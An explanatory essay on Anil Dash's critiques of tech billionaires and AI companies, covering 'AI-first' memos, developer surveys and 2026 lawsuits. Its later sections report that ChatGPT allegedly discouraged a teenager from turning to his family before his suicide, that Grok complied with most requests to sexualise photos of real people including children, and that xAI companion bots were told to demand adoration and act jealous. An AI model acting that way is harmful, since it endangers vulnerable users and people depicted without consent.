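# Anil Dash on who controls AI: tech billionaires, investors and accountability

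## Who Anil Dash is, and his 2023 account of how tech leaders became radical

Anil Dash is an American technology entrepreneur and writer who has kept a personal blog since 1999. Since 2023 he has used it to argue that a small group of rich executives and investors, whom he calls "tech tycoons", sets the public story about artificial intelligence and the direction of the technology. He also argues that this group has drifted into extreme politics and that very little now holds it to account. His argument mainly concerns Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X; and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

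In two posts from February and July 2023, Dash laid out his theory of how people at the top of the tech industry came to hold strange beliefs about themselves and their critics. Neither post mentions AI or names any tycoon, but his later case against the AI companies builds on this theory.

### An insider with interests

Dash spent his early career at companies that made blogging software, and joined one of them, Six Apart, in 2003. Big Think describes him as its "Chief Evangelist". He then directed Expert Labs, a non-profit that helped federal policy makers draw on citizens' expertise. Later he ran Glitch, a site where people build and share small web applications, which the cloud company Fastly bought in 2022. According to *About Anil Dash*, he also served for a decade on the board of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, and advised the Obama White House on digital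 strategy. He has also raised venture capital (VC), money that investment firms put into young companies in return for shares, expecting most of the companies to fail and a few to pay very well.

Unlike most critics of the industry, Dash knows the executives and investors he writes about, or used to know them. He says he often met them "long before they came to wield so much power".

Dash had also taken sides in several of these disputes before he set out to explain them, though that doesn't make him wrong. He sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and was a founding board member of Data & Society, an institute that EFF's *Anil Dash* describes as studying technology's effects on society and culture. While he ran Glitch, the company voluntarily recognised its workers' union, the first tech startup to do so by his account. In 2014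 he and Kevin McCoy built an early system for verifying digital art on a blockchain. According to the encyclopedia entry *Anil Dash*, others have since called it the first implementation of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), and Dash has criticised how people now use the idea.

A bigger difficulty is how Dash's circle was selected. In *The tech tycoon martyrdom charade*, Dash (2023) reports that founders he still talks to are "increasingly aghast" at what passes for normal conversation among the leaders who dominate the headlines. He concedes that the group is "a bit self-selecting", because he has only kept up with those who, in his view, have a moral compass, so their disapproval is to be expected.

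### The quarrel over "techno-optimism"

In early February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman called for "techno-optimism", which he described as the only good solution to current problems. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and it had made him the most visible executive in the field. Dash replied that Altman had the word backwards. HOLO's *Tech Entrepreneur Anil Dash Takes Down OpenAI's Sam Altman and Techno-Optimism* (2023) quotes his reply: "Being critical of extractive and exploitative technology is optimism." People who insist that new technology should not come at the expense of vulnerable people believe that it can be built without hurting them. Dash sees the cynics as those who treat criticism as hostility to technology.

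On 13 February, Altman posted a prediction that AI would be the greatest force for economic empowerment "we have ever seen". Fortune (2023) reported the retort that it could equally be the greatest force for disenfranchisement. Decential's *We'll do better stuff* recounts that on 30 May Altman also signed an open letter calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. The letter warns of existential risk, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. That risk concerns everyone at some later date, while Dash was asking who is harmed by the technology now, and signing the letter does not answer that question.

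In October, Andreessen published a 5,200-word manifesto that repeats "We believe" 113 times. According to Fortune (2023), it lists social responsibility, trust and safety work and tech ethics among the enemies of techno-optimism. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and frequent critic of the industry, replied that he was a techno-optimist too, as Fortune (2023) noted in comparing Altman's milder version with Andreessen's. Dash had made the same point eight months earlier, and the manifesto fits his complaint about people who hear criticism as an attack on technology itself.

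### How the bubble is supposed to work

Dash's label for the leaders' shared beliefs is "VC Qanon", after QAnon, the American conspiracy movement whose followers believe that a secret cabal controls public life. The February post supplies the social and financial side of the mechanism. The psychology is mostly in Dash's *"VC qanon" and the radicalization of the tech tycoons* (2023), from July. Put together, the steps run like this:

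1. Nobody becomes a billionaire by accident. A person has to want wealth and power more than anything else, and gives up family, stability and community to get them.
2. That life is insular. It leaves few people around who will tell a tycoon that he has lost the plot.
3. Flatterers and fellow billionaires fill the space. Each tycoon has built a career on being the genius who sees what others miss, so praise for his exceptional mind can lead him almost anywhere, and the group push one another towards more extreme ideas. Dash puts the inner monologue as "I must be smart, look how rich I am."
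4. They increasingly take in only media that they have funded and that their own admirers make.
5. Opposition then feels like persecution. As movements to limit the tycoons' influence gained strength, Dash writes, the tycoons lashed back and tried to put everyone else in their place.
6. Sensible founders and executives keep quiet, because even well-established ones depend on the same people for investment and business deals. With them silent, the extreme voices are the ones left talking.

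The last step of Dash's account is the strongest because it doesn't require guessing what anyone thinks. A founder who depends on a particular investor for the next round of funding has a reason not to insult him, whatever either of them believes. Dash made a similar claim about ordinary tech workers in 2025. The step is also convenient for Dash, because if fear keeps witnesses quiet, the absence of named witnesses counts as a sign that he is right. Readers can't tell whether his view is shared by a frightened majority or by a small group of his friends.

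The economist Paul Krugman gave the idea its largest audience. He had made a similar argument in December 2022, when he wrote about Musk's takeover of Twitter that the very privileged live among people who would never dare tell them they are behaving badly. *Elon Musk and the cult of the genius entrepreneur* (Fox, 2022) quotes the passage. In the same month, Krugman (2022) wrote that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, might do the public a service by tarnishing the legend of the genius entrepreneur. On 7 July 2023 he quoted Dash's line about the "cultural and social bubble" in the *New York Times*, and Dash published his second post in response the same day.

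In another column that summer, Krugman used the idea to explain why climate denial, vaccine denial and enthusiasm for cryptocurrency so often turn up in the same wealthy men. He argued that people who got rich by defying conventional wisdom come to think they can master any subject without consulting those who have studied it, and that other rich men then confirm them in this belief. He credited the second point to Dash as "V.C. QAnon". The column offers a reason, missing from Dash's account, why the beliefs take the form of contempt for experts. It adds no evidence about the bubble, for which Krugman relies on Dash, whose own source is his acquaintances.

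### Deluded, or lying?

Dash says the tycoons are caught in a "mass delusion", and in July he writes that he would pity them if they were not doing so much harm. But in February he says that the powerful people playing out the charade are often "keenly aware they are lying", because the lie works as a weapon against their targets.

Both can be true, since some tycoons may believe what others only find useful, and one man can sincerely feel persecuted and still knowingly smear a particular critic. People who repeat a useful falsehood among friends who applaud it may also end up believing it, which would fit Dash's account rather well. But he never says which of these he means, or which tycoons each applies to. This makes his theory very hard to refute, because a sincere outburst counts as delusion and an insincere one as tactics. The remedies also differ. Honest friends might help a deluded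 man, but they would have little effect on a liar who is getting what he wants, who will stop when lying starts to hurt him.

Dash's account also has a problem with timing. Tech founders were already rich, insulated and flattered in 1999 and 2012, when most of them were comfortable Democrats, so those conditions alone cannot explain why they later became radical. Dash does include a possible trigger, the growing opposition to the tycoons' influence, but others have described it more fully. The Irish Times' *Public mood swings against the sultans of Silicon Valley* traced the billionaires' sudden hostility to Democrats to a loss of public admiration, which wealth cannot always buy. On that reading, the bubble mattered because people outside it had stopped praising them.

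### Other explanations of the turn to the right

The plainest alternative explanation is money. In *Gilded Rage*, from October 2025, Krugman interviewed the journalist Jacob Silverman about his book of the same name. Silverman said that before the 2024 election, many civil and criminal investigations involved these men or their investments, so some supported Donald Trump out of "self-preservation" as well as ideology. He said the crypto industry had become the biggest donor of any industry in that election, and that a new wave of defence startups wanted government contracts. He also dates the turn earlier than most people do, to the upheavals of the Covid years and to San Francisco's local politics, where the investor David Sacks backed the recall of a reformist district attorney.

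Silverman's account only partly competes with Dash's, though. He too describes men who respect nobody's expertise but that of their friends, and The Bulwark's review of his book, *Why Our Tech Overlords Took a Hard Right Turn*, emphasizes their bubbles and yes-men as well as their Saudi investors and their dislike of taxes and regulation. Money alone does not easily explain Musk's politics. Walker (2026), in *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, observes that SpaceX relied on NASA contracts to get started and that Tesla needed electric-vehicle subsidies to reach a profit, yet Musk backed a candidate who opposed electric vehicles and wanted Musk to lead large cuts in public spending.

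The New Republic's *Elon Musk Has Always Been Like This. So Has Silicon Valley*, published just after the 2024 election, argues that nothing changed. It says the region has harboured eugenics and anti-democratic thinking for decades, that an adoring press covered this up, and that Musk is merely "revealing his true nature". This fits the investor Peter Thiel, whom Silverman describes as a right-winger since college, but it fits Musk less well. *Silicon Valley's Selfish Embrace of Trump*, which the same magazine published a few months earlier, reports that in 2020 Musk gave the maximum to a handful of politicians in both parties and nothing to the presidential race, and that each year he liked to advertise Tesla's perfect score on a gay-rights index. He may have been hiding his views, but the simpler explanation is that they changed.

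Andreessen's certainly did, and he has explained why at length. In a January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, he described an unspoken bargain, "the Deal", under which a founder built a company, got rich, gave the money away and enjoyed the approval of the press and of Democratic presidents. He backed every Democratic nominee from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, except in 2012, when he backed Mitt Romney. He says the bargain began to break down in 2013, when young employees began pressing social media companies over hate speech and misinformation. In the *New York Times* he called these employees "some version of radical Marxist". One technologist's commentary on that interview, *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, describes the same years as a moral awakening that America needed.

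Andreessen then came to object to the Biden administration's policies on crypto and AI. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces an extract in which he accuses the administration of a "terror campaign" against crypto, saying that founders lost their bank accounts and regulators sued without ever defining the rules. He says that in May 2024 senior White House staff told him and his partner Ben Horowitz that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" under direct government control, with no room for startups. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that the meetings left him "very scared" and played a key part in his endorsement of Trump.

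This account is open to question. His interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that the administration would have described its aim as American leadership in AI, with safeguards against enemies obtaining the technology. Altman, whose company stood to gain from any such plan, disputed the story. TechCrunch reported him saying that OpenAI had been in rooms with officials and other companies, but never for anything like that. The meeting may explain the endorsement, but it came too late to explain the estrangement. Dash was describing radicalised investors fifteen months earlier, and Andreessen himself says he had begun to wonder what was going on by 2018 or 2019.

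### What founders told pollsters, and where the money went

The best survey of tech founders dates from February 2017, before all of this. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Greg Ferenstein polled founders whose companies had raised venture capital, about 600 company leaders by the Cato Institute's count. The median respondent was a millionaire running a company of 100 employees, according to Good Authority. Three quarters had voted for Hillary Clinton. More than 75% rejected libertarianism when asked about it directly, and they supported redistribution and higher taxes. But their views on regulation, especially of the labour market, resembled those of Republican donors.

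In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) concluded that the elites of one industry can share distinctive preferences, so wealth alone does not determine a person's politics. The combination of preferences they found was stable only while Democrats left the industry alone. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) noted the Biden administration's antitrust suit against Google and guessed that founders had also moved right on Covid rules, race and free speech, but admitted that he had no survey evidence for this.

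Donations give a later picture, and a split one.

| Whose money, 2024 election | Where it went | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 richest Americans, all industries | Over 80% to Republicans | Common Dreams, from a *Washington Post* analysis |
| The top 100 billionaire families, all industries | 70%, about $1.84 billion, to committees backing Republicans | Fortune, from the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness |
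| The communications and electronics sector | About 80% to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft | Political Wire, quoting the *Wall Street Journal* |

The figures from Common Dreams and Fortune (2026) are dollar totals, which a few enormous gifts can swing. Musk's contribution to Trump, more than $130 million by The New Republic's figure, would make up about 7% of that $1.84 billion. Neither list is limited to tech. Still, together with the sector figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025), they make it hard to say that Silicon Valley as a whole turned right. A small number of very rich people did, but most of the money from the rest of the industry did not shift. A study of American corporate elites in ProMarket found a similar gap beyond tech, with most chief executives remaining conservative while senior managers now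 lean strongly liberal.

Dash's theory predicts such a gap, since the bubble he describes encloses only the people at the very top. Self-interest predicts it too, since they had the most to lose from antitrust suits, crypto enforcement and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which Andreessen and Horowitz cited when they endorsed Trump. Isolation and flattery don't explain why a tycoon would end up on the right in particular. Self-interest can, and the 2017 survey had already identified the issue that would divide founders and Democrats. In the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, the *Washington Post*'s analysis similarly cites anger at the Biden administration's policing of the industry and a Republican Party that courted tech leaders with support for crypto and a promise to limit AI regulation.

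On this evidence, business interest explains which way the richest moved politically, and roughly when, better than Dash's bubble does. The bubble may explain how far some of them went afterwards, and Musk is Dash's best example. In November 2023 Musk replied "You have said the actual truth" to an antisemitic post about the "great replacement". Protecting Tesla's subsidies gave him no commercial reason to do that. No survey has followed billionaires over time to see whether the isolated ones move furthest.

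## 2025: whose view of AI the public hears

In 2023 Dash described tycoons who listen mostly to one another. In 2025 he argued that their isolation was affecting everyone who works for them, because chief executives had begun ordering staff to use AI for reasons that had little to do with the work.

### The "AI-first" memos

Tobi Lütke, who runs the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, issued the first of these orders on 20 March 2025. He told employees that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", and that teams wanting more people or resources would first have to show that AI could not do the job. Performance reviews would include questions about AI use. According to BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*, he then published the memo on X because, he said, someone was leaking it. In late April Luis von Ahn,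 head of the language-learning company Duolingo, issued a similar memo, which the programmer Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog. Duolingo would gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could handle, consider AI use in hiring and performance reviews, and let a team add staff only if it could not automate more of its work.

In *"AI-first" is the new Return To Office*, Dash (2025) asked why executives needed a memo to get employees to use AI. He had worked in offices when spreadsheets, email and the web arrived, and nobody had to make employees report how much they used them. He argued that if AI tools are as good as executives claim, competent people will adopt them unprompted. He uses them himself for weekend programming, which he admits he isn't very good at. He concluded that AI helps most with things a person does badly and is probably the wrong tool for someone who excels.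 He therefore argued that a chief executive who imposes it on everyone seems to think the whole staff is mediocre.

Dash thinks the memos are really meant for other executives and investors, who share private group chats, repeat one another's phrases and prove that they belong by being hard on their workers. He thinks return-to-office orders served the same purpose and were often a reaction to the power workers had shown in the racial-justice activism of 2020. He drafted a deliberately dull policy as an alternative to a mandate. Under it, the IT department checks some tools for security, reliability and so on, and employees use them if they find them helpful. Nielsen, who endorsed the post in a note under the same title, recalled employers whose compliance rules kept him from getting even the design program Figma for his team.

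Dash offers little evidence of copying beyond the similar wording. Two memos within six weeks, with nearly the same clause about reviews, do look like a fashion, and TechSpot lists Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that assess staff in this way. But Lütke sent his memo to his own employees before showing it to anyone else, which is odd if he wrote it to impress other chief executives. He also gave a reason for requiring staff to use AI that Dash doesn't answer. Lütke calls using AI well "an unobvious skill" in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and says that many people give up after one disappointing prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that he also told staff in the memo to experiment and to share their failures as well as their successes. A beginner can get a correct sum from a spreadsheet on the first try, but if AI tools take longer to become useful, people who would benefit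 from them may give up too soon.

Most developers were already using AI tools before either memo, though. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used them in 2023 and 62% in 2024. That supports Dash's view that useful tools spread without compulsion. It also means that executives did not simply force AI on the profession.

In April 2026 von Ahn said that Duolingo had stopped evaluating employees on their AI use, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘I’m not going to force you’*. Staff had asked whether he wanted them to "use AI for AI's sake", according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*, and he decided that reviews should consider how well people do their jobs. The new policy is close to the one Dash had drafted. It came about because employees questioned their boss about AI, which Dash had by then said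 tech workers were too afraid to do.

### The argument of "The Majority AI View"

That claim comes from *The Majority AI View*, which Dash (2025) published in October. He says engineers, product managers and others in technical jobs hold remarkably consistent opinions about AI. They think LLMs are useful, but also that the hype is absurd, that companies are forcing the technology on everyone and that its promoters ignore valid criticism. In their view, all this makes it harder to focus on the uses where LLMs might help.

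According to Dash, the public never hears this because the press mostly repeats stories about a few companies' products, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The criticism reporters do include generally comes from outside the industry and concerns the harms done by "Big AI", Dash's name for the few large companies that dominate the field. He considers that criticism vital, but finds it galling that reporters overlook insiders, because the first credible warnings came from people big tech companies had pushed out.

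Dash says the insiders keep quiet out of fear. Companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff, often in ways he believes were meant to frighten those who remained. He also accuses tech leaders of collaborating with "the current regime" to punish free speech and of firing people who dissent. A middle manager may therefore worry that calling AI an ordinary technology will seem not enthusiastic enough. As a result, the public assumes that what a few companies sell is the only kind of AI possible. Dash thinks people could build AI that uses creators' work only with their consent, keeps to environmental commitments and isn't controlled by a handful of giant companies.

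Dash says technical workers want everyone to treat AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a tool whose effects will spread gradually and that societies can govern it much as they governed earlier technologies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor.

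Dash is blunter and tells AI's promoters to "stop being so goddamn creepy and weird about the technology". He objects to their treating AI as a religion partly because he finds it embarrassing, but the complaint is also practical. People can report bugs in a normal product, decline to buy it or demand that a regulator look at it. Someone who believes AI is destined to transform everything has little patience with any of that and may, as Dash puts it, gamble the entire stock market on AI.

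### Is it really the majority?

The boldest figure in the post, "virtually 100%", refers to "tech experts I talk to", a self-selected group like the founders Dash relied on in 2023. *Worth Reading*, a networking blog post that recommends his article, says only that "many engineers" who have tried AI would call it useful but overhyped.

Surveys are a better test, particularly when they're anonymous, because frightened workers can then answer honestly. Stack Overflow, on whose board Dash once sat, asks tens of thousands of programmers about AI every year. The figures below come from its *Developer Survey 2025* and *Developer Survey 2026*.

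| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to using AI in their work | 60% | 62% |
| Of these, very favourable (share of all respondents) | 23% | 32% |
| Unfavourable | 20% | 22% |
| Answers to the question on attitudes | 33,412 | 14,428 |
| Trust in AI's output | 33% trust its accuracy, 46% distrust it | 48% trust it when they can easily verify it, 12% don't trust it for most tasks |
| Answers to the question on trust | 33,244 | 14,304 |

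The 2025 results look much like "useful but overhyped". Most respondents liked using AI, yet two thirds complained of solutions that were almost right, and only 4% said the tools handled complex tasks very well. The totals don't show how many people both viewed AI favourably and distrusted its accuracy, but with 60% favourable and 46% distrustful, the overlap could be anywhere from 6% to 46% of developers. Dash's view may be more common than that, because distrusting AI's accuracy is a harsher judgement than thinking its promoters exaggerate, but the survey's AI section had no question about hype.

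Stack Overflow calls the 2026 trust figures a huge increase on the previous year, but it had changed the answer options, so the two years are not comparable. Only 7% of respondents in 2026 trust AI with important work decisions, which fits Dash's description of mainstream tech culture as "thoughtful, nuanced and circumspect", though the growth in strong enthusiasm fits it less well.

These respondents are not a random sample either. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), they choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who have left the site for chatbots are therefore less likely to see the survey, and they may be some of AI's keenest users.

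One smaller piece of evidence from October 2026 is gloomier. Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, found that the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so developers may have started subtracting the time they spend correcting AI's work, or a different mix of people may have answered.

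The consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in five countries. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% said they use AI more often than necessary to meet their employer's expectations, and 47% said their employers judge them on how much they use AI and not on the quality of their work. This is the best support for Dash's claim that companies are forcing AI on people. But 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely, and 33% would rid the world of AI altogether, which is very different from wanting to treat it as a normal technology.

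A majority of developers probably do think that AI is useful and needs checking, but Dash is wrong to describe them as nearly unanimous. He leaves out a large group of enthusiasts and a sizeable group who would like AI to go away.

### Who gets quoted, and who keeps quiet

Dash cites no count of whom reporters quote, but an older one gives him some support. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT by four years. It also counts chief executives and engineers together, so it cannot show whether reporters neglect engineers in particular. Dash includes the trade press in his complaint, and that part now looks overstated,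 because the Atlassian and Adaptavist surveys both produced headlines about disappointed developers.

The most detailed reporting on fear in the industry came six months before Dash's post. An April article by Politico (2025) begins with Mark, a politically moderate founder who found a fawning post on a founders' forum about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's campaign of cuts to the federal government. He typed a reply calling DOGE a front for purging political opponents. Raw Story's *'The terror is real'* reports that Politico also spoke to investors, engineers and public relations people, many of whom asked for anonymity because they feared a backlash. The Benton Institute's *‘The Terror Is Real’* adds that many people in the industry were "increasingly terrified" to criticise Musk's work out loud.

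The Associated Press (2025) found similar caution that month at a protest against Trump in San Jose. The tech worker directing thousands of marchers with a bullhorn would not give his full name. One marcher had last demonstrated at the start of Trump's first term, when he and his Google colleagues walked out over immigration restrictions. Google's co-founder and its chief executive joined that walkout.

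Dash was right that tech founders as well as employees were keeping quiet in 2025, evidently out of fear. But they were afraid to criticise Musk while he held power in Washington, which is a different risk from calling a chatbot overrated. The Adaptavist survey is more relevant, since 37% of its respondents worried that they could lose their jobs if they did not use AI. Even that worry is about using the tools, and a developer can use them all day while openly complaining about them.

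### Insiders who are more alarmed than Dash

Much of the alarm about AI comes from people other than executives with something to sell, though Dash writes as if those executives were the source of the awe surrounding it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award for research that modern AI is built on, signed the same letter about extinction that Altman signed in May 2023. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

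In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their companies' strongest models are unsafe to release. By Dash's reasoning, the public should hear from these employees, who work inside Big AI. Their view is close to the opposite of "it's just tech", and it is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because holding back a model costs their employers money.

Progress in 2026 has also made "just tech" harder to defend. AI systems can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In April 2025, Dash advised that AI is probably the wrong tool for people who are great at something. That advice has dated quickly, at least for programming.

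In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag well behind what it can do, even if the models are strong, because organisations change slowly and are reluctant to hand over work where mistakes could have serious consequences. Some figures in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) fit this. Of developers who work with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. However, AI has spread quickly among programmers, with the share using it rising from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

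Slow adoption also doesn't protect against a model that does damage inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards that engineers already use with dangerous systems. The worried employees doubt that these safeguards are enough for the newest models.

Dash could be wrong in this argument and still be right about control. If the strongest models are too dangerous to release, a few executives are deciding for everyone whether to release them anyway, and it matters even more who can overrule them. But his preferred alternative, small AI systems that communities run themselves, would be harder to defend in that case, because community ownership would not make a dangerous model safe.

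## February to May 2026: the case against Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and the question of accountability

On 18 February 2026, Dash published *How did we end up threatening our kids’ lives with AI?* (Dash, 2026). He charges that ChatGPT has repeatedly encouraged children to kill themselves, and that Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, generates sexualised images of children, which the company "makes available commercially to paid subscribers". He gives five reasons why this happened and predicts that nobody will punish the companies for it.

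### What Grok produced

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tool into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person. Users asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group estimated from this sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

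The estimate for children is uncertain. It rests on about 100 images, or one in 200 of the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. People can also disagree about how old a generated person looks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding by describing it as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a legal category narrower than "sexualised". But even a tenth of the estimate would be 2,300 images in 11 days.

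Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", which doesn't contradict the estimate, because an image can be sexualised without nudity. He also suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, suggests a more routine problem. It draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. One, who worked with the image generator, estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025. Two people said that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children.

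xAI at first answered journalists with the words "Legacy Media Lies", as Fortune (2026) reported. It then limited image generation to paying accounts, which is probably what Dash means by selling the images to subscribers. The company did charge for a tool after learning what people had made with it, but that is different from selling images of children as a product. On 14 January X began to block images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. The *Post* found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app.

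Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that they removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now runs Grok, replied that it had tightened its protections promptly and that the "bad actors" who misuse the tool should be prosecuted. The company had made the same argument in July, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. xAI was then defending itself against suits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Both the user and the company could be responsible, since a user can commit a crime with a tool that its maker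 designed carelessly.

### What ChatGPT's accusers allege

The best-known case against ChatGPT concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. It later denied responsibility, telling the court that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

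OpenAI's admission establishes that its product has a weakness. Dash does not distinguish this from the claims that the weakness caused a particular death and that OpenAI is liable for it. He presents those claims as settled, but the courts have yet to decide them.

Dash is also wrong to assure parents, in a follow-up post, that "not even other LLMs" behave this way. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. If the danger comes from long, intimate conversations with any chatbot, a school that replaces ChatGPT with a rival may not make its pupils much safer.

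### Five causes

The first cause Dash gives is the fear of falling behind. Google's researchers published the 2017 paper behind today's LLMs, but OpenAI had the hit product in 2022, and Google's leaders panicked. In Dash's view, executives concluded that it was acceptable to ship anything that helped them catch up. This fits xAI well. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in meeting after meeting Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok. Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings. It entered the top ten during the scandal, and its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same days of December.

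The second is that tech leaders came to regard accountability as "woke". Dash writes that many of them blamed Google's slow start on employees who worried about harm, and Google got rid of people who had warned about AI. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. KEYT carried a report in which one source said Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok "for a long time". Three safety staff announced they were leaving around the time he complained to employees about limits on the image generator, though the report does not establish that he pushed them out. The staffing comparison also counts against Dash's argument, because OpenAI had far more safety staff than xAI and still faces lawsuits over suicides.

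His third cause is headed "Product managers are veterans of genocidal regimes". Product managers decide which features a product has, and Dash says a huge number of them learned the job at Facebook, now Meta. Human rights organisations have found that Facebook helped fuel the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Dash thinks its alumni picked up a habit of breaking their own rules, apologising, and doing it again until people stopped complaining. Because so many people in the industry have worked there, raising an ethical objection can mean insulting a colleague or the boss.

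This is his weakest argument. He gives no count of these managers and connects none of them to a decision about ChatGPT or Grok. People who have worked at Meta also don't all share the same ethics. David Evan Harris, one of the experts who criticise AI companies in the *Post*'s investigation, worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023.

Fourth, companies reward employees when people use their features. A system that counts uses of an image generator doesn't distinguish a holiday card from an abusive picture, and it records a teenager's dependence on a chatbot as engagement. xAI wanted engagement. The *Post* obtained instructions for xAI's companion chatbots to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to act extremely jealous. The reporting shows what Musk measured, but not that anyone's pay depended on it.

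Grok's lack of safeguards has a simpler explanation than bonuses or former Facebook staff. Musk owned the company, sometimes slept at its offices and disliked restrictions on the product. More importantly, nobody inside the company could overrule him, so any check had to come from outside. Dash's fifth cause is that friends of the industry have disabled those outside checks.

### David Sacks and the front row

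Dash's main example is David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. He claims that Sacks has so many conflicts of interest that "it's impossible to know how many", because nobody in the administration obeys even the basic rules on disclosure and divestment.

The *New York Times* found that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, held 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. Sacks had sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He kept the rest under ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on policy that affects his own investments.

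Dash has a stronger case about what remains hidden. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a 2025 *Times* investigation, notes that the public filings omit the value of the remaining stakes and the dates of sales, so outsiders can't work out whether Sacks profited from his post. The government ethics scholar Kathleen Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the arrangement. If he is right about the approval, it should worry Dash more than rule-breaking would, because a regulator can't punish what the government has permitted.

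Sacks left that post in late March 2026, five weeks after Dash's article. The Daily Signal reported that he would co-chair the president's council of advisers on science and technology, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Dash also writes that the leaders of the Big AI companies "all" attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. *Donald Trump's inauguration* (Davies, 2025) reports that Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai did. Huang did not, and The New York Times' *Microsoft and Nvidia, the tech giants taking a quieter approach to Trump* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella wasn't among the executives standing behind Trump either.

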